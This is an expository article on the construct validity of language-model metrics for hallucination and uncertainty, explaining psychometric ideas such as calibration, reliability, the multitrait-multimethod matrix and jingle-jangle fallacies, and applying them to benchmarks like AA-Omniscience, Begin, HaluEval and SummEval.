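# Construct validity of metrics for hallucination, uncertainty and drift in language models

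## What it means for a metric to measure what it claims

A language model's false statements read as fluently as its true ones, and researchers call the false or unsupported ones hallucinations. They have built many metrics to detect hallucinations, estimate how unsure a model is, score how closely an answer keeps to its source, and track how far a model's behaviour drifts over time. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading such a score as a measure of the property in its name. The term comes from psychology, where researchers testing intelligence and anxiety had long faced the same problem of measuring something they could not observe directly.

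Suppose a detector gives an answer a "hallucination score" of 0.8. A reader cannot tell from the number alone whether it means an 80% chance that the answer contains a falsehood, the share of sentences for which the detector found no support, the share of repeated attempts in which the model answered differently, or a point on an arbitrary scale where higher means worse. The right response depends on which it is. An 80% chance of falsehood is reason enough to discard advice about a drug dose, but a different answer in eight of ten attempts is harmless if the request was to name a river in France.

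### What a good detection rate leaves open

Developers commonly defend a detector by reporting its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. For example, a detector might give five answers scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and a human checker might mark those at 0.9 and 0.6 wrong and the other three right. The wrong answer at 0.9 outscores all three right ones. The wrong answer at 0.6 outscores the right ones at 0.4 and 0.1 but not the one at 0.8. The wrong answer therefore scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

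The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five scores by ten leaves it at 0.83, although 0.8 becomes 0.08. The developer therefore cannot read 0.8 as an 80% probability of error just because the AUROC is high. That reading would require showing that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers scored near 0.8 are wrong.

A second, more serious gap is that the AUROC is the same whether the detector responds to falsehood or to length. Suppose the same five answers are 200, 150, 90, 60 and 20 words long. Ranking them by word count gives exactly the detector's order, and therefore the same AUROC of 0.83. Length may well be a confounder, meaning a property that influences both a metric and the thing researchers compare it with. A long answer contains more statements that could be wrong, and its length may also raise the detector's score.

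### Constructs, and readings of scores

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguished between using a test to predict an outcome and using it to measure a trait. They imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation.) That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety must also consider other explanations. For example, it might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat over bad marks. Cronbach and Meehl therefore added more evidence to the example. The test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks and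 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, which makes the ambition explanation harder to defend.

A construct is a postulated property that is reflected in test performance but that nobody observes directly. The operationalisation is the procedure that turns it into a number. For a detector, the construct might be the model's uncertainty about a question, and the operationalisation might be to ask the question ten times and count the distinct answers. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a case where confusing the two did harm. Software that selects American patients for extra medical help used the cost of a patient's care as its measure of need. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs because their access to care differed, and Black patients made up only 18% of those whom one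 such model selected.

The right-or-wrong labels used to compute an AUROC are themselves an operationalisation of some construct. Cronbach and Meehl thought it often arbitrary to treat one imperfect measure as the criterion for judging the others. Their counterexample was the thermometer, which people first trusted because it agreed with the sense of touch. It then proved more regular than touch (melting points of the same material varied little on it), and kinetic theory eventually explained why mercury expands with heat. By then, touch was no longer the standard for judging thermometers. A detector could in principle become more trustworthy than its labels in the same way, but its developer would need evidence of that kind, beyond mere disagreement with the labels.

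Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treated validity as a property of how a test's scores are interpreted rather than of the test itself. On that view, nobody can certify a detector as valid without specifying how its scores will be interpreted. There may be good evidence that answers scoring above 0.8 deserve a human check, but none that those answers are probably false. Messick named two ways an interpretation can fail. Construct underrepresentation means the measure is too narrow, as when a detector checks names and dates but ignores invented causes. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when children's scores on a history test depend mostly on how well they read, or a detector's score rises with the length of the answer.

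Evidence that supports an interpretation of a score in one population also may not support it in another. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well on people. The dog scores zero, at least partly because it cannot read. A similar problem arises when a law firm runs a detector on ten-page summaries but its makers tested it only on one-line trivia answers.

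Jacobs and Wallach sort the possible evidence into seven kinds. Applied to the hallucination score, they come out as follows.

| Kind of validity | What it requires of the hallucination score |
|---|---|
| Face | The scores look plausible to someone who reads the answers |
| Content | The detector covers all that the definition of hallucination includes, and nothing else |
| Convergent | The score rises and falls with other, validated measures of hallucination |
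| Discriminant | The score correlates with measures of other properties only so far as those properties really go with hallucination |
| Predictive | The score forecasts related facts that the detector did not use, such as later corrections by users |
| Hypothesis | The score bears out well-founded expectations, for instance more hallucination on obscure subjects |
| Consequential | The effects of acting on the score are acceptable |

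These are matters of degree, and none is enough alone. Agreement between two measures can mislead if nobody has validated either. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of scores that predict reoffending but use arrests as a proxy for crimes. Such scores would agree with one another and share the same flaw. If a new metric agrees perfectly with an old one, it is probably unnecessary. A metric's incremental validity is how much it adds to prediction beyond the measures already available.

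### Jingle and jangle

The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they capture different things because their names differ. Wikipedia credits the idea of the jingle fallacy to Thorndike and the term "jangle" to Truman Kelley's *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927). Kelley's example of jangle was "achievement" and "intelligence", which people treated as distinct although the evidence showed a large overlap.

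*Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) illustrates jingle with two personality measures that are both called "orderliness". One contains the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything", but a person can be spontaneous and still be tidy. The paper also reports that one database of psychological tests holds more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures, most of them rarely used, which leaves plenty of room for both jingle and jangle errors.

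*Beyond redundancy* gives a plausible reason why jangle gets most of the attention. Standard statistical tools detect redundancy fairly easily, but someone has to suspect that a shared label hides a difference before looking for it. Shared labels can hide differences in language model research too. One "hallucination" score may compare an answer with the document the model was given, to check source faithfulness, while another may compare it with facts about the world, to check factuality. A summary that correctly repeats an error in its source passes the faithfulness check but fails the factuality check.

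Both kinds of suspicion can be tested. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, recommends stating in advance how strongly each of the two measures should correlate with outside variables, then comparing the results. If two metrics measure the same construct under different names, they should correlate with answer length, question difficulty and human error marks in nearly the same way. If these correlations differ, either any shared name was misleading or one of the metrics also measures something else.

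### Reliability

Before comparing two metrics, researchers need to know how consistent each one is. Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement error, writes an observed score as a true score plus random error, X = T + E, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in X that comes from T. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance reflects true differences and 30% is measurement error (*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, 2026). Researchers can't observe T, so they estimate reliability, for instance by scoring the same outputs twice and correlating the results. Jacobs and Wallach cite a respected New York teacher whose "value-added" effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although teaching rarely changes that much in a year.

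Reliability also determines how small a difference between scores is worth noticing. The typical error in a score is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability). Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, calculated this for METEOR, an automatic metric that compares a generated text with a reference text. Its scores for a set of summarising models had a standard deviation of 0.38 and a reliability of 0.966, which gives a typical error of about 0.07. A gap between two models smaller than that is of little interest.

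A word counter returns the same number every time. As a hallucination detector it would be perfectly reliable, and nobody would think it valid.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. They argued that every test combines a trait with a method, and that its scores vary with both. Variation due to the method is called method variance. To separate it from variation due to the trait, a researcher needs to measure at least two traits with each of at least two methods.

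Here is such a matrix with invented numbers. The constructs are source faithfulness (whether the supplied text supports the answer) and the model's uncertainty. Each is measured by repeated sampling and by an LLM judge. Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times, then treating claims that don't recur as unsupported and the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output, in this case with one prompt about support and another about how unsure the answering model seems. Higher scores mean less faithfulness or more uncertainty, and all the correlations are calculated on the same set of answers.

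| | Faithfulness, sampling | Uncertainty, sampling | Faithfulness, judge | Uncertainty, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, sampling | – | | | |
| Uncertainty, sampling | 0.65 | – | | |
| Faithfulness, judge | 0.55 | 0.20 | – | |
| Uncertainty, judge | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.65 | – |

Campbell and Fiske would have put each measure's reliability on the diagonal. They set four requirements. First, measures of the same construct by different methods should correlate well above zero, and they do, at 0.55. Second, that correlation should exceed the one between measures that share neither construct nor method, and it does, since the latter is 0.20. Third, it should exceed the correlation between different constructs measured by the same method. The toy matrix fails this requirement, because that correlation is 0.65. Fourth, the constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever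 the method, which takes at least three constructs to check.

Faithfulness and uncertainty scores correlate at 0.65 when one method supplies both, but at only 0.20 across methods. The two constructs may be linked because models invent things when they are unsure, but such a link would also appear across methods. The shared method could explain the excess. A judge might mark down any long answer on both prompts, and an open-ended question might make the samples vary more, which would raise both sampling scores.

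Each score can be treated as the sum of three independent parts, one common to all four measures, one specific to the construct and one specific to the method, with a total variance of 1. Measures that differ in both construct and method share only the common part, so its variance equals their correlation, 0.20. Measures of the same construct by different methods also share the construct part, so its variance is 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35. By the same reasoning, the variance of the method part is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45. The three variances add up to 1, so these imaginary scores contain no random error, yet the method accounts for more of their variance than the construct does. The 0.55 correlation would look encouraging if a developer reported it alone, because it doesn't show how much the method contributes.

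Most of the published matrices that Campbell and Fiske could find had more method variance than trait variance. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that they reprinted, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, while classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.13 with courtesy scores on a word-association test.

The common part, 0.20 in the toy example, is the hardest to interpret because it may reflect a true relation between the constructs or something that both methods share. Campbell and Fiske found this problem in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used verbal and pictorial questions. One analysis attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor, which could have been workshop experience or skill with multiple-choice forms. They judged the factor uninterpretable without methods that differed more. The problem is severe for language model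 metrics, since nearly all of them work on text and many use a language model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main criterion because LLM judges work in the same medium as the models they rate and may share their biases.

### When low agreement is only noise

Random error pulls correlations towards zero. If the errors in two measures are independent, then

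observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

If two uncertainty estimators have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 and their true scores correlate at 0.9, their observed correlation will be only about 0.58. Measurement error multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, which is about 0.65 here. A researcher who didn't know the reliabilities might report that the estimators agree only moderately and probably measure different things. But even if both measured exactly the same quantity, their observed correlation could not exceed about 0.65. Low agreement is therefore evidence against convergent validity only when both measures are known to be reliable.

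Unequal noise can distort a whole matrix. If the judge's scores in the toy example have a reliability of 0.5 and the sampling scores have no error, the agreement across methods drops from 0.55 to 0.39, and the correlation between the judge's two scores from 0.65 to about 0.33. The judge now appears to meet the requirement it failed before, only because its scores are noisier.

The formula also fails in the other direction when two estimators are computed from the same ten sampled answers. Because both depend on the same draws, their errors are not independent and their measured agreement is too high. Drawing separate samples for each estimator removes this problem but requires twice as many samples.

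### When indicators need not agree

We should expect a construct's indicators to converge only if the construct causes them. Psychometricians call such constructs reflective. Height is one example. Ten ruler readings of the same height differ by small errors around one true value, and a reading far from the rest would be a bad reading. A model's uncertainty is plausibly reflective too. If it exists as a single state, then scattered answers, low probabilities on the chosen words and hesitant phrasing should tend to occur together.

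Other constructs, usually called formative, are sums of their parts. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, allow for both kinds by requiring a definition to explain how a concept "either causes or is defined by" what one can observe. Their running example is the amount of text in a model's output that demeans social groups. They count several linguistic patterns, such as likening a group to animals or to a disease, and add up the counts. An output with more of one pattern need not have more of another.

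A "hallucination rate" that adds up fabricated citations, wrong dates and contradictions of the source is a composite, so low correlations among its components do not refute it. Its meaning depends on which faults are included and how they are weighted. Two models can have the same total even if one invents court cases and the other misdates battles. The total still has to agree with an independent count of the same faults. A developer who responds to evidence that the components disagree by calling the metric a composite should therefore publish the list of faults and their weights.

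### From psychology to language models

Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas into machine learning through work on fairness, where disputes over formulas were often disputes over what fairness means. Xiao and colleagues applied them to metrics for generated text in a framework named MetricEval, which covers a metric's stability on repeated scoring, its consistency across the items of a dataset, its agreement with an established criterion and its construct validity. In practice, researchers have tested only some of these properties. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) observe in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that early work on LLM judges relied mainly on convergent validity, and that researchers correlated the judge's scores with human ratings but seldom asked which property of a text both measured.

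Xiao and colleagues tested whether expert ratings of summaries distinguish the qualities they are meant to measure. They used SummEval, a collection of 1,700 news summaries by 17 models, in which three experts had rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They arranged the correlations between ratings in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, with the experts as the methods and the four qualities as the constructs. Different experts' coherence ratings correlated between 0.69 and 0.81. A single expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated nearly as much, between 0.65 and 0.71, although the two qualities have separate definitions. Validating an automatic metric against these ratings therefore cannot clearly show whether it measures coherence or relevance.

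G-Eval, a metric that prompts a language model to grade each quality separately, did worse. The coherence score from its GPT-4 version correlated 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings and 0.75 with their ratings of both fluency and relevance. These figures compare rankings of 17 models, which make 136 pairs, so a gap of 0.10 means that about seven pairs are ordered differently and could easily be chance. The high correlations across all the qualities are less likely to be chance, and G-Eval's scores for supposedly different qualities often correlated above 0.70 with one another. SummaQA, an older metric based on question answering, tracked the experts' consistency ratings slightly less closely than G-Eval's consistency score did. Xiao and colleagues still preferred it as a measure of consistency because it did not track any of the other three qualities.

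## What hallucination metrics count, and whether they agree

The experts who rated the SummEval summaries for consistency compared each summary with its source article. Other researchers measure hallucination by comparing a model's output with facts about the world or with the model's other answers to the same question, or by relying on users' opinions of the output. They all call the result a hallucination score, so readers may assume the scores measure the same thing (the jingle fallacy). It makes sense to find out what each score counts before asking whether the scores agree.

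### One word, several properties

Suppose a news article describes repairs to the Forth Bridge without saying when it opened, and a model's summary adds that it opened in 1890. The date is correct but nothing in the article supports it, so the added claim passes a test of factuality but fails a test of source faithfulness. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) defines factuality relative to a record of the world at a given date. The record's date matters because "the bridge is closed for repairs" may be true in May and false in July.

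Researchers often divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, but these terms also have more than one meaning. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), surveys use "intrinsic" for internal inconsistency and "extrinsic" for unsupported outside facts. In FaithBench, a benchmark of summaries, an intrinsic hallucination is a contradiction and an extrinsic one is an addition that is both unsupported and false. The 1890 date is unsupported but true, so it is extrinsic in the surveys' sense but not in FaithBench's.

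Other metrics would classify the same sentence differently. RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers based on retrieved documents, would put the date in its category for baseless information. FActScore, which splits a text into small claims and checks each against a knowledge base, would count the date as supported if the knowledge base mentioned it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, call a statement a hallucination only if the model makes it without qualifying language and an expert judges it incoherent, false or unverified. Under their definition, a wrong year might not count as a hallucination if the model qualified it with "probably".

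### Rates with different denominators

People who agree that a hallucination is a wrong answer can still report very different hallucination rates. Suppose model A answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and 180 incorrectly, and declines to answer the other 120, while model B answers more of them correctly but seldom declines.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 700, 180, 120 | 900, 80, 20 |
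| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 18% | 8% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 80% |

Model B makes fewer than half as many false statements, yet it has the higher rate in the last row because it fails on only 100 questions and guesses at 80 of them.

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the last definition for AA-Omniscience, its benchmark of 3,000 factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partly correct answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that benchmarks which reward right answers and do not penalise wrong ones encourage models, and the laboratories that train them, to attempt every question. A rate that leaves out right answers captures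 this readiness to guess, but it does not measure how often users will meet a falsehood. The share of wrong answers among all questions or among attempts is a better guide to that. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's overall index of model ability treats knowledge and guessing as separate properties, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%.

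In the autumn 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but was much less likely to decline a question it could not answer correctly. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining 32% that it answered wrongly, was therefore about 69%. Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly.

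Changing the denominator can also erase a large difference between models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, with accuracies of 39% and 16%. GPT-5 was therefore wrong on about 49% of all questions and Haiku on about 22%. But GPT-5 also gave many more right answers. Although its hallucination rate was about three times Haiku's, an answer from either model was almost equally likely to be wrong. Leaving partly correct answers aside, about 56% of GPT-5's answers were wrong and about 58% of Haiku's.

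Some readers misinterpret these rates. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a newsletter article, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, then reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Those figures add up to 142%, so they cannot have the same denominator. Under the company's own definition, the model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting that from the 54% accuracy gives about 14, close to the net score of 13 that the article reports.

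The arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) concludes from hallucination rates of 86% and 28% that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much as GLM-5.2. The rates don't support that conclusion without the models' accuracies. If GPT-5.5 had answered 60% of the questions correctly and GLM-5.2 only 25%, they would have been wrong on 34% and 21% of all questions, a ratio of 1.6.

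Across 86 models, net scores on AA-Omniscience's public and private questions correlate at 0.991. Because both sets use the same method, this is evidence of reliability and not of validity in Campbell and Fiske's terms. The benchmark's hallucination rate also may not carry over to summarising. Norman and colleagues describe a leaderboard by the company Vectara that uses a trained model to check summaries against their source documents. A model that invents case law when answering from memory may still summarise a document faithfully, so the two leaderboards could rank it very differently without either being wrong.

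### A score belongs to a detector and a benchmark

When Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, in October 2026, most models' net scores fell although the models had not changed. Belikova and Rykov argue that detectors' scores depend on the benchmark just as much. They write the score of a detector d on a benchmark B as

S(d; B) = the average, over the cases in B, of μ(ℓ̂, ℓ).

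Here ℓ is the benchmark's label for a case, ℓ̂ is the detector's output converted to the same form, and μ is the rule for scoring the match. The detector supplies only the raw output. The benchmark's makers choose the cases, labels and scoring rule, and whoever runs the comparison chooses the conversion. A detector that gives each answer a probability of error needs a threshold for comparison with yes-or-no labels. A detector that checks claims one at a time needs a way to split the answer into claims, and the number of claims becomes the denominator of its score.

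Benchmarks also differ in where their errors come from. Some collect errors that models made while doing the task normally. Others provoke errors, as PsiloQA does by withholding the text a model needs to answer. Others use errors written deliberately, such as the hallucinated responses that ChatGPT wrote for HaluEval. Belikova and Rykov warn that detectors may then respond to traces of how the errors were made. On HaluEval, for instance, a detector might score higher by recognising ChatGPT's style.

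The choice of scoring rule affects results most strikingly when detectors must mark the exact words that are wrong. Suppose a summary states that the bridge "opened in 1790". An annotator marks all three words and a detector marks only "1790". A rule that requires identical boundaries gives the detector 0. Character IoU, which divides the number of characters both marked by the number either marked, gives 4/14, or 0.29. Span Coverage F1, which Belikova and Rykov propose, gives 1 because the detector's span lies inside the annotator's.

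In one illustration, a single prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotation marks characters, words, named entities or sentences. Each type of annotation has its own metric, so the range reflects differences in both annotation and metric. A second analysis changes only the metric. It uses English answers from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which several people marked the errors in each text, and treats one person's marks as the prediction and the others' combined marks as the reference. In 376 cases, the prediction lay strictly inside the reference.

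| Scoring rule | Average score on the same 376 predictions |
|---|---|
| Identical boundaries (exact span F1) | 0.032 |
| Overlap with a minimum coverage (DetEval-1D) | 0.281 |
| Character IoU | 0.503 |
| Character F1 | 0.605 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 1.000 |

The perfect score follows from how they selected the cases. A detector that marked a single character inside each error would also score 1.000 while covering only 3.1% of the erroneous text, so they recommend reporting an overlap measure as well. When they compared each annotator with the majority of the others, the annotators averaged only 0.288 on exact span F1. A detector that scores 0.29 might therefore look useless even though it agrees with the annotators as well as they agree with one another.

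### Do the metrics converge?

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, put convergence to a direct test with six types of metric:

- overlap of words with a reference answer or with the source;
- similarity of meaning, including K-BertScore, which compares a response with the source;
- two trained evaluators from a suite called UniEval, one for consistency and one for groundedness;
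- Q², which turns a response into questions and checks whether the source gives the same answers;
- classifiers of whole responses, namely Critic, trained on dialogue, and an LLM judge that they call GPT-4, although the model was the smaller gpt-4o-mini;
- an ensemble that combines five of the scores.

They generated responses with 37 models, ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, for two of their four datasets. The other two, Begin and HaluEval, already had labelled responses. Begin contains replies from older models such as GPT-2 and T5 in conversations based on a supplied text, and people marked the replies as faithful or not. HaluEval pairs correct responses with ones ChatGPT fabricated. The comparison with labels therefore covers far fewer than 37 models, none of them recent.

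The metrics ranked responses in largely unrelated orders on all four datasets. K-BertScore and Q² had a mild positive rank correlation on all four, while UniEval's consistency score and the LLM judge had a moderate negative correlation on Begin. The only data on which several metrics agreed substantially was the part of Begin built from Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations about encyclopedia articles.

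Agreement with the labels varied just as much. The table gives weighted F1 scores. The F1 score for hallucinated responses combines the share of flagged responses that were hallucinated with the share of hallucinated responses that the metric flagged. The weighted score averages this with the corresponding score for faithful responses, weighting each by the number of responses in its class. The first column of scores shows what a rule that flags every response would get.

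| Data | Flag everything | Critic | LLM judge | UniEval consistency | K-BertScore | Q² | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU-DoG | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Begin, TopicalChat | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
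| HaluEval, question answering | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Annotators marked about 83% of the CMU-DoG replies and 82% of the TopicalChat replies as unfaithful. UniEval's consistency metric flagged all but one of the 2,950 CMU-DoG replies and all but one of the 3,805 TopicalChat replies. Kulkarni and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each metric of this kind its best F1, so no threshold gave this metric a better F1 than flagging nearly every reply. K-BertScore behaved the same way, as did the ensemble, which they otherwise recommend. On TopicalChat, no metric did better than flagging every reply, and the LLM judge did slightly worse.

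Metrics that flag nearly everything also seem to agree with one another. Two metrics that flag every reply are right about the same 83% of replies, and the overlap of more than 80% between UniEval's consistency metric and K-BertScore on these two sets could easily be mistaken for convergence. Critic flagged 96% of the CMU-DoG replies, so a rule that flags everything would match 96% of its labels regardless of what the replies said. Kulkarni and colleagues call this a mirage. A correlation coefficient avoids the problem, because a score that never varies cannot correlate with anything.

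The LLM judge was the most consistent metric, but its instructions do not separate source faithfulness from factuality. The judge chose one of five descriptions for each response, and the researchers counted two of them as hallucination: the response conflicted with the reference text, or it contained everything in the reference and more. Counting additions as hallucination makes sense for source faithfulness, but the researchers also did so on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where they meant to measure factuality. An answer that added a true detail missing from the list of accepted answers could therefore count as a factual hallucination.

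Refusals also scored differently across the metrics. Because Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, they scored well on Critic and the LLM judge but poorly on K-BertScore, since a refusal shares little meaning with the source.

### Copied words

Agreement with human labels can also mislead when a property simpler than the construct would produce the same agreement. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) showed this for an earlier generation of metrics. Using the SummEval ratings for 16 summarising models, it compared FactCC and DAE, two metrics trained to recognise unfaithful summaries, with density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. Density agreed with the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC.

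DAE correlated 0.38 with the human ratings and 0.76 with density. For FactCC the figures were 0.36 and 0.59. If density itself correlates about 0.38 with the ratings, the usual formula for a partial correlation shows what DAE adds once copying is held constant:

(0.38 − 0.76 × 0.38) / √((1 − 0.76²)(1 − 0.38²)) ≈ 0.15.

DAE's incremental validity over a measure of copying was therefore small.

A summary made of copied sentences will usually be faithful, so copying is relevant, but it is a poor guide for models that rephrase. When Durmus and colleagues compared models in pairs, DAE agreed with human ratings about which model was more faithful for 80% of all pairs, and density did for 81%. Among models that copied little and had high human ratings, DAE was right for 38% of pairs and density for 40%, both worse than chance. Some of the drop may come from the selection, since models with nearly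 equal ratings are hard to order. But a version of the metric trained to ignore density was right for 59% of the same pairs and 85% of all pairs, so the differences in these models' human ratings were not all noise.

In conversations based on Wikipedia articles, density and the share of copied words both tracked human judgements of groundedness better than two trained metrics did. For dialogue in general, Durmus and colleagues tested a response's length and its perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. A combination of the two beat every trained metric on one of three datasets and came close to the best on another. Those trained metrics scored a response's overall quality rather than its faithfulness.

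Stronger language models have since replaced FactCC and DAE, and today's metrics may not rely on copying as much. But Kulkarni and colleagues cite Godbole and Jia (2025), who found that fact-checking metrics still contradict one another and often misjudge which system is better.

### Poor metrics or several constructs?

Hallucination metrics may correlate weakly because they measure the same property poorly or because they measure different properties well. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by testing the metrics on outputs that are faithful to their source but factually wrong, such as a summary that accurately repeats a false claim. A sound faithfulness metric should score that summary higher than a sound factuality metric would.

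| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the source | Neither kind of metric should flag it | Only a factuality metric should flag it |
| Not supported by the source | Only a faithfulness metric should flag it | Both should flag it |

If a faithfulness metric and a factuality metric disagree mainly about true but unsupported statements and false but supported ones, they are probably measuring different constructs. If they also disagree about statements that are both true and supported, at least one of them is inaccurate. This test requires two labels for every output, one for support and one for truth, and many outputs whose labels differ. Begin and HaluEval have only one label per response. Belikova and Rykov point out that a yes-or-no label of this kind also lumps together contradictions, unsupported additions and swapped names.

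The limited evidence suggests that poor metrics explain most of the disagreement. UniEval's consistency metric did little better than a rule that flags everything on any of the five datasets, and no choice of construct would explain that. Critic and Q² are more informative because both are supposed to measure faithfulness to a supplied text. Critic scored 0.83 on Wizard of Wikipedia and 0.53 on HaluEval's questions, while Q² scored 0.45 and 0.87. It seems likelier that each suits a different kind of text than that one was mislabelled by its developers and actually measures factuality. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute Critic's success on Begin to its training on dialogue, but that does not explain why it did badly on HaluEval's dialogues.

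Random error is a weak explanation here, since most of these metrics return the same score for the same text every time. Label errors could matter more, and so could biases that an LLM judge shares with the models it grades.

### When expert answers score as hallucinations

Another way to expose a poor metric is to apply it to answers known to be good. Norman and colleagues collected 64 questions about voting procedures and medical complaints. A political consultant and a physician supplied answers, which the researchers took as ground truth, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same questions. The researchers then calculated twelve scores for each answer, using a fine-tuned language model for some of them.

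The physician's answers received a considerably worse total hallucination score than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The averages for the parts of the total explain why.

| | Factual claim density | References to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Political consultant | 10.71 | 1.54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on politics | 11.60 | 0.57 |
| Physician | 14.93 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on medicine | 4.97 | 1.78 |

For the political answers, the total is almost exactly the first column minus the second, which is 9.18 for the consultant and 11.03 for the model. The same subtraction gives about 14.9 for the physician and 3.2 for the model. None of these quantities depends on whether the claims are true. The total rises when someone makes many factual claims and falls when they mention evidence, so it mostly measures writing style. When the researchers asked the physician what he would cite if he had to, he answered "med school".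 Four of the other scores were zero for every group of answers, so they could not distinguish between the groups.

Norman and colleagues conclude that experts must help build a hallucination benchmark from the start. They had written the medical questions themselves and brought in the physician only for the answers, whereas the consultant had helped write the political questions. Earlier involvement might have produced medical answers with sources in them, but the formula would still not have taken truth into account. The comparison also rests on one expert in each field and a model that is now very old. It is still convincing evidence that the metric does not measure factuality, because the metric gives bad scores to answers that its users have agreed to treat as correct.

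### A scale of perceived hallucination

Müller and colleagues instead measure hallucination by asking users. Their System Hallucination Scale has ten statements, such as "The response was factually reliable", which people rate from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The scale has one favourable and one unfavourable statement for each of five dimensions: factual accuracy, source reliability, logical coherence, deceptive presentation and responsiveness to correction.

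In the validation study by Müller and colleagues, 193 people each tried and rated two of five chatbots, giving 386 evaluations. They asked at least three questions whose answers they knew or could easily check, and at least three trap questions, such as one about a chemist who never existed. The questionnaire's ten items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87, which is good. Alpha estimates reliability from how closely the items vary together. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the trap questions probably raised alpha, because they spread the ratings out and alpha tends to rise with the spread.

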